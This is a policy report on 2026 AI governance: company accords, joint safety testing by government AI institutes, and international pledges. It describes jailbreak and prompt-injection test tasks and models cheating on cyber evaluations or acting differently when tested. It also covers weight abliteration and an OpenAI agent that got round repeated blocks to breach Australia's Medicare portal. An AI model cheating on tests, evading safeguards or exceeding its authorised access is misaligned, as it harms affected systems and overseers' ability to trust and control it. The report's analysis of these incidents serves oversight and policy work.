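The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's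 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that trust and innovation did not conflict, and that companies earn trust through safety. Londono, at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

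### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text, the Dumfries House Principles, is also the least specific. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists staff from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants.

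According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call caution at the frontier common sense. Under them, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, serve people and the environment, and widen access to education and fulfilling work. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports some firmer wording: humans must keep the decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom, and no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.

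A company that took the rule on killing literally would have to refuse to supply weapons that choose their own targets, but no company has to take it that way. Faisal points out that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, and the Ditchley Foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. The companies' comments were warm and general. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said that developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke more urgently, saying that the world needed time to get the science right and that the time left to do so was shrinking, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

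### The letter on slowing down

Employees of competing laboratories had already asked governments for help with the pace of development. On 28 July 2026, about a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, they published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

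They argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, with each generation perhaps arriving faster than the last. If such a system had goals its developers did not intend, people might have little time to notice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause.

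In September Amodei went further and argued for slowing the development of advanced AI. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Yet the accord that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president signed later that month did not limit the pace of development.

Competitors' public support for a slowdown suggests that at least some of them see themselves in a stag hunt. This is weak evidence, because a company that hoped to gain ground while its rivals paused would also have good reason to express support.

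### Why companies cannot settle the pace alone

Competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. If three laboratories agreed not to release stronger models for six months, their customers could argue that they had been denied a better product. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

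Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for example by limiting an agreement to one dangerous ability and showing that they remain free to compete on everything else, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

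The law leaves more room for other forms of cooperation. Competitors can generally share technical information about a threat if they leave out prices and product plans. They can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and American courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. A joint request to the government, such as the July letter, therefore carries much less legal risk than a private agreement to slow down.

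Lehane said that collective safety mattered more than an antitrust exemption. A bill by the senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson wrote in September that the proposal had reportedly been added to a defence act, but that AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of the year. As Kitson describes it, the exemption would cover exchanging warnings but not agreeing to delay a model.

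Even with a full exemption, companies would still have a reason to cheat, as teams do in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues when enmity is high. The industry's potential rewards are very large. Basu reported that around the time of the accord OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman did make one concession in the name of safety, saying that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But delaying the sale does not slow research or assure competitors about what OpenAI is training.

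Companies cannot check one another, either. They can see a rival's public releases but not its training runs or unreleased models. In the July incident, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If a developer can take days to discover what its own model has done, a competitor is unlikely to notice a secret training run. The accord's auditors do not fill this gap, because they report to the audited company's board and examine its controls, not its compliance with a shared limit. Experts told Nolan that laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

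Finally, every agreement leaves some companies out. Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the Dumfries House Principles but did not sign the White House Accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller American developers have complained that they were not kept informed about a separate voluntary framework, which the government worked out with leading companies in August. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments in December 2024, but these do not require them to match an American slowdown.

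Only governments could bring the two groups under one limit, and the US government has so far declined to do so. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). American companies that slowed down together would therefore risk letting Chinese developers catch up.

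## What do the governments' AI institutes do together?

Governments' AI institutes have technical staff who can inspect companies' unreleased models if the companies let them, which competing companies cannot do for one another. The institutes of nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that has run three joint tests and written a first guide for evaluators. Its members have learned a good deal about why two competent teams get different scores from the same model, but they have limited influence over what a company does with the score.

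### How an institute gets access to a model

An institute's evaluators give a model tasks and grade what it does. To measure its hacking ability, for instance, they may ask it to break into a simulated company network. They also try to get past its safeguards. Some institutes write testing software that others can use, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Moonshot from Singapore.

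Anyone can test a public model, but testing one before deployment normally requires the developer's consent. The American institute signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and it now has agreements with five developers. That autumn, the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the test among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes, but also saw Britain leaning against forcing developers to hand over their models.

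The kind of access evaluators get affects what they can learn. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish access to a model's inputs and outputs from access to its internal workings, and cite research that found inputs and outputs alone insufficient for many rigorous audits. Evaluators may also need a version without the usual filters, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. In July 2026 the British and American institutes measured the hacking skills of US models with system-level safeguards disabled, a test that an outsider using the public versions could not have repeated.

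The company still decides whether to release the model. The EU AI Office is an exception among the ten members because it also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, not a testing agreement. Two months later the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the text in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so other governments could not read what American companies had agreed to or copy the terms.

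### Ten members

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The main democracy indexes disagree on whether Singapore is a democracy. At the founding meeting, the members signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, also reported more than $11 million in funding for research on AI-generated content.

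After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became its coordinator, responsible for helping to shape a common scientific approach and for turning the members' discussions into written guidance during 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

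### One model, three scores

For the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests and accepted that some were probably too easy for current models, because the aim was to compare methods, not to produce new findings about the model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives these results:

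| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after the teams fixed their code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, including questions with no answer | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans even used the same examples, yet their scores were the furthest apart. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer could be. Once they aligned both, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6.

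The reading gap had a different cause, which debugging could not remove. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the other two scores are closer to what a casual user would get. If a regulation had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

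The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented in February 2025, addressed that problem. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated about 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results.

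Speakers of each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, one model gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

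A third AI model, which was not being tested, graded the same answers. Its grades differed from the human judges' grades in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The automated grader often accepted such answers because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader passed the answer, but the human judge failed it because it helped with the request.

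Human judges also had difficulties. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so complying with a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation was legal. Most languages had few annotators, and the published scores come from a single run of each test, so small differences between languages mean little.

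The network also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, using a public set called Cybench and a private one from France. Its summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), is mostly about procedure. It reports that the institutes spent less time working out why results differed because they had agreed on their prompts at the start.

### Agents

The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or emails. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

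The stronger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The pass rates also don't separate danger from incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't get its tools to work. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A more capable agent might pass more of the innocent tasks without being safer, or might complete more of the criminal ones.

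Automated grading was less reliable than it had been for chatbots. The two grading models' judgments differed from humans' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. The graders classed one request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the other strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered most. The better model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on one set and a tenth on the other. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment mattered more, and turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused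 four failures in ten attempts.

The institutes also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to Seah and colleagues, more randomness hurt Model E but hardly affected Model F. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models, so a developer who relied on it would adjust the wrong one.

### Tests by two institutes

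By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth published exercise by the whole network. Some members have worked in pairs instead. The third exercise showed that agents can mishandle private data even when nobody attacks them, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint test. They announced it in January in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, which describes agents doing ordinary office jobs that involve sensitive information.

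The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. They published their findings a week after its release and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

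This assessment was closer to what a government needs than the network's exercises had been, because it examined a newly released model, described a specific danger and came out within days. But the institutes could only issue a warning, and the assessment did not require Moonshot to delay publishing the weights.

### What the best-practice document asks of an evaluator

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent body. Much of the advice would have prevented problems in the joint exercises.

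An evaluator should first write down why the test is needed and exactly what ability it should measure. The evaluator should then choose a test that is neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and consider whether its questions were in the models' training data.

The evaluator then tunes the prompts and settings to bring out the relevant ability. This must be done on different questions from those used for the final score, or the score will partly measure how well the evaluator has tuned the test. A rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. The evaluator records the model version, the company hosting the model, the randomness setting and whether safeguards were on.

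During the test, the evaluator starts with small trial runs, asks each question several times and keeps complete logs. Human judges check a sample of the automatic grades, and someone reads the transcripts because a score can be too high or too low. A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested, or it may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online. In the UK institute's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated without being prompted in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

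Under the network's guidance on comparability, graders should always apply the same criteria to every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still get different reading scores for Llama, though readers of their reports could at least see why.

The guidance omits several kinds of evaluation that governments worried about biological weapons or loss of control need: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could agree on a score but disagree on whether it is alarming. And it does not require countries to accept each other's findings.

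### Questions the members left open

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, among them that evaluators should state their purpose, make their work repeatable and report uncertainty. NAAIMES, in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, also listed five questions on which they had not settled:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm
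- what to test first when money, people and time are short
- which methods and results to share, and which to keep secret
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone

Three institutes had published papers by the time the network met in Seoul in July, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. The Singaporean paper, which deals with whole systems, recommends realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what finding would change it. They can then start with a light test and investigate further only if it finds something.

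Canada's institute, which addressed secrecy, argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous details such as test questions on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and new ways to break safeguards. Publishing these could help an attacker, and developers could end up training on the questions, which would make the test useless. But withholding them prevents outsiders from repeating the most important tests, so a government without access to the secret material has to trust the institute that ran them. The guidance in *Best Practice* does not solve this, because it depends on detailed records that others can check.

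None of the three papers addresses standard report forms or theories of harm. The lack of theories of harm matters more, because a minister has little basis for deciding whether a hacking score of 32% is tolerable if the institute doesn't say who might use that skill and against what.

### Who runs the tests

The ten members do not take part on equal terms. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute, while Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

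Kenya's part grew. In the second exercise its staff judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the grading method. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but public records show no dedicated computing power. Canada's similar position suggests that national income is not the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

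This division of labour can affect the results. In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's experts could spot the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the grader. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which is not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

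### A changed American institute

The United States helped found the network and still has great influence in it, but its institute's job has changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. The following February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the purpose of CAISI's membership as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and said CAISI would also advocate US interests in the network.

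By the autumn of 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Technical work continues, and in October the company Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks that came out of a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

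Other members have reason to want both American expertise and a second opinion. Most of the leading developers are American, so a network without the United States would lose its closest link to them. But a foreign government may wonder whether the American institute would publish an unwelcome finding about an American company, or treat a Chinese model fairly. British participation in the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, makes its fairness more credible. There is no comparable check on whether the American institute publishes unwelcome findings about an American model unless another institute has its own access to that model.

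### What happened to "safety"

The new name changed the network's stated purpose more than its daily work. The first joint test was already meant to improve methods rather than decide whether a model was safe, and so were the other two. All ten members stayed, and several, including the institutes of Singapore, South Korea and Canada, kept "safety" in their own names. Members have continued to test for fraud, data leaks and hacking.

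The emphasis has nevertheless moved towards trust and adoption. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, presented the change as a way to build the trust that lets countries benefit from the technology. The 2026 guidance is meant for governments and for businesses choosing an AI product. It mostly covers what models can do, and leaves aside how they tend to behave and whether their safeguards hold. A narrower technical programme may have helped keep the United States in the network, though the members have not given that as a reason for narrowing it. They plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

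## What have governments promised one another?

When an AI institute finds a dangerous ability in a model, nobody has to act on the finding unless a law or an agreement requires it. Governments have made their main international promises about advanced AI in five texts. Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. The other four are political pledges, which a government can abandon without breaking any law.

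| Text | Signatories | Legally binding | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Adopted by the G7 for companies to follow | No | OECD publishes companies' own reports |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe AI convention, opened for signature September 2024 | European Union, United Kingdom, United States, Canada, Japan and others | On states that ratify it, once it is in force | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties |
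| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission | No | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Nobody |

### Bletchley and Hiroshima

At Bletchley Park the signatories accepted that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that texts from many international bodies also pair great opportunity with great risk. Governments can all sign such a statement even if they disagree about what to do. The Bletchley signatories also agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and write domestic policies, which could differ between countries. They gave developers of frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety,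 but did not require tests or set deadlines.

The declaration led to steps that its text did not require. Governments at the summit commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and at the next summit, in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The agreement between the United States and China was less durable. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

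The Hiroshima code came from the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States and Japan. It lists eleven actions for developers, including testing models throughout their life, protecting them from theft, publishing their limitations and working towards sharing information about incidents. The G7 governments mostly asked companies to act and promised little themselves.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. A company answers a standard set of questions about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had submitted answers by that April, and the OECD updated the framework in May 2026. The common questions make companies easier to compare, and a company that has publicly described a practice will find it awkward to drop. But the OECD does not audit the answers,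 and a company that sends none faces no penalty.

### A treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States signed it on the first day, under President Biden. A state that has signed the convention but not ratified it only has to avoid defeating its purpose. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

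States that ratify the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require assessments of risks and impacts, give people whose rights AI has violated a way to seek redress, and consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. Each state must have an independent oversight body and report to a conference of all the parties within two years and periodically after that.

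These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may either apply the treaty's rules or address the risks another way. The treaty excludes national defence and mostly excludes systems still in research, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A frontier developer's unreleased models could therefore fall outside most of it. The treaty has the strongest legal form of the five texts but contains little about the tests, capability thresholds and shutdowns that matter most for frontier models.

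### The Call for Control

The leaders who issued the Call on 21 September 2026 addressed those subjects directly. They made three requests, in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
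- United Nations members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Only the second request is mainly about the signatories' own work. The first is odd, because a company can later drop a testing requirement it set for itself. Testing becomes mandatory in the ordinary sense when a legislature requires it, and the leaders did not promise to propose such laws. Some of them already had one in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

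The third request commits United Nations members only to explore the idea of an institution, and the leaders set no threshold for when it would convene states. Two governments could therefore endorse the Call with very different limits in mind.

Its wording on access for all regions probably helped to broaden support. Kenya and South Africa signed, and a promise of trusted evaluation may be worth more than another set of principles to a government that can't test frontier models itself. However, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Three of the six signed a different text in Paris seven weeks later.

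### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the talks that produced the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as the first signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI or the civil society groups.

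The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focusing on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The institutes' network, NAAIMES, could help make results comparable. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings and create a public repository, which might hold benchmarking tools, stress-test results and instructions for red teams.

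Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known. Their commitment to shutdown mechanisms covers internal use as well as training, which matters because a model can do damage before its developer sells it. It does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people run. For those copies, developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

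The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that now gives evaluators limited access could keep it limited. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential, and governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. They were less definite about incidents. They saw value in agreeing how to classify them and in promptly sharing news of serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other signs of coming harm, and they said they would explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" might help. No clause specifies how soon a company must report an incident, or to whom.

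Versions of the Declaration differ on verification. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch version list it among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, since the Declaration creates no inspectors, secretariat or complaints procedure. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Declaration lacked enforcement power, and pointed out that the signatories had set no shared risk limits.

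### The missing powers

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris talks, but the United States did not sign the text. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris text.

American companies are taking part without their government, which is a problem because the signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. In the United States, the main federal arrangements for testing frontier models are voluntary. American developers must still follow the AI Act when they offer models in Europe, so the promise has some force, but it adds little to what European law already requires.

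The two largest AI powers gave different reasons for keeping their distance from such efforts. At the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models instead. The United States objects to new international controls as such, whereas China objects to blocs, so it might still join a text it had helped to write.

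Neither pledge was limited to democracies, and Bahrain signed both. Including it does the other signatories little harm when the subject is test results or incident reports, but the promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation is harder to rely on in a country without strong civil liberties.

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway both endorsed the Call and appeared on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany, Singapore and Australia endorsed the Call but were not on the Paris list, although Australia had just learned from painful experience why incident reporting matters.

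### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

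Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

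Each delay had a different cause. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, and a shutdown mechanism is no use to a company that has not noticed a problem. For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia. A deadline could have removed most of that delay. The government itself caused the last nine days of delay, and better reporting by companies would not have helped unless the report had gone to someone who recognised its importance.

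Classification was part of the problem. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but made the event look like a routine server fault. The more alarming fact was that an AI agent had got round repeated blocks to finish its task. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. The government's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), agreed that they were inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures suited malicious hacking but could not readily identify a new kind of incident. A common classification system would address this weakness directly, yet it is one of the points on which the Paris signatories promised least.

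Earlier pledges had not prevented the delay. The Hiroshima code already included a request for developers to work towards reporting incidents to governments and others, and OpenAI had taken part in the pilot of the OECD's reporting framework. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour.

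Australia has since moved towards legislation, which is due in 2027. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this created no duty to report and set no start date. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes announced plans that go further, with compulsory reporting and a new regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds "significant penalties".

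A national law of this kind would mainly help the country that passes it. If an AI agent broke into a Kenyan ministry next, Australia's regulator might never hear of it, and other governments might not know to check their own systems for the same weakness. States addressed a similar lack of warning about nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to notify any state that the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to name a contact point that is always available.

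AI incidents are harder to fit into such a scheme because no radiation reading shows that something has crossed a border, and a company is usually the first to know. But a permanent contact point, a deadline and a short list of events that everyone must report would cost little. Governments also wouldn't have to reveal how capable their companies' next AI systems are. According to the race models, revealing this can be dangerous when a contest is close.

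### What pledges achieve without the force of law

Agreements between governments have sometimes changed a great deal without being legally binding. In 1988 a committee of central banks and supervisors from a few rich countries agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. Supervisors could calculate the ratio and already had authority over the banks. But the ratio was an imperfect measure of safety, since many banks that met their capital requirements before the 2008 financial crisis were still far too fragile.

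Governments tend to keep their pledges less often where compliance is expensive. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea promised to roughly halve the phosphorus and nitrogen they released into vulnerable waters by 1995. Most met the target for phosphorus, which they could reduce through sewage treatment and changes to detergents, but most missed it for nitrogen, which came largely from farms.

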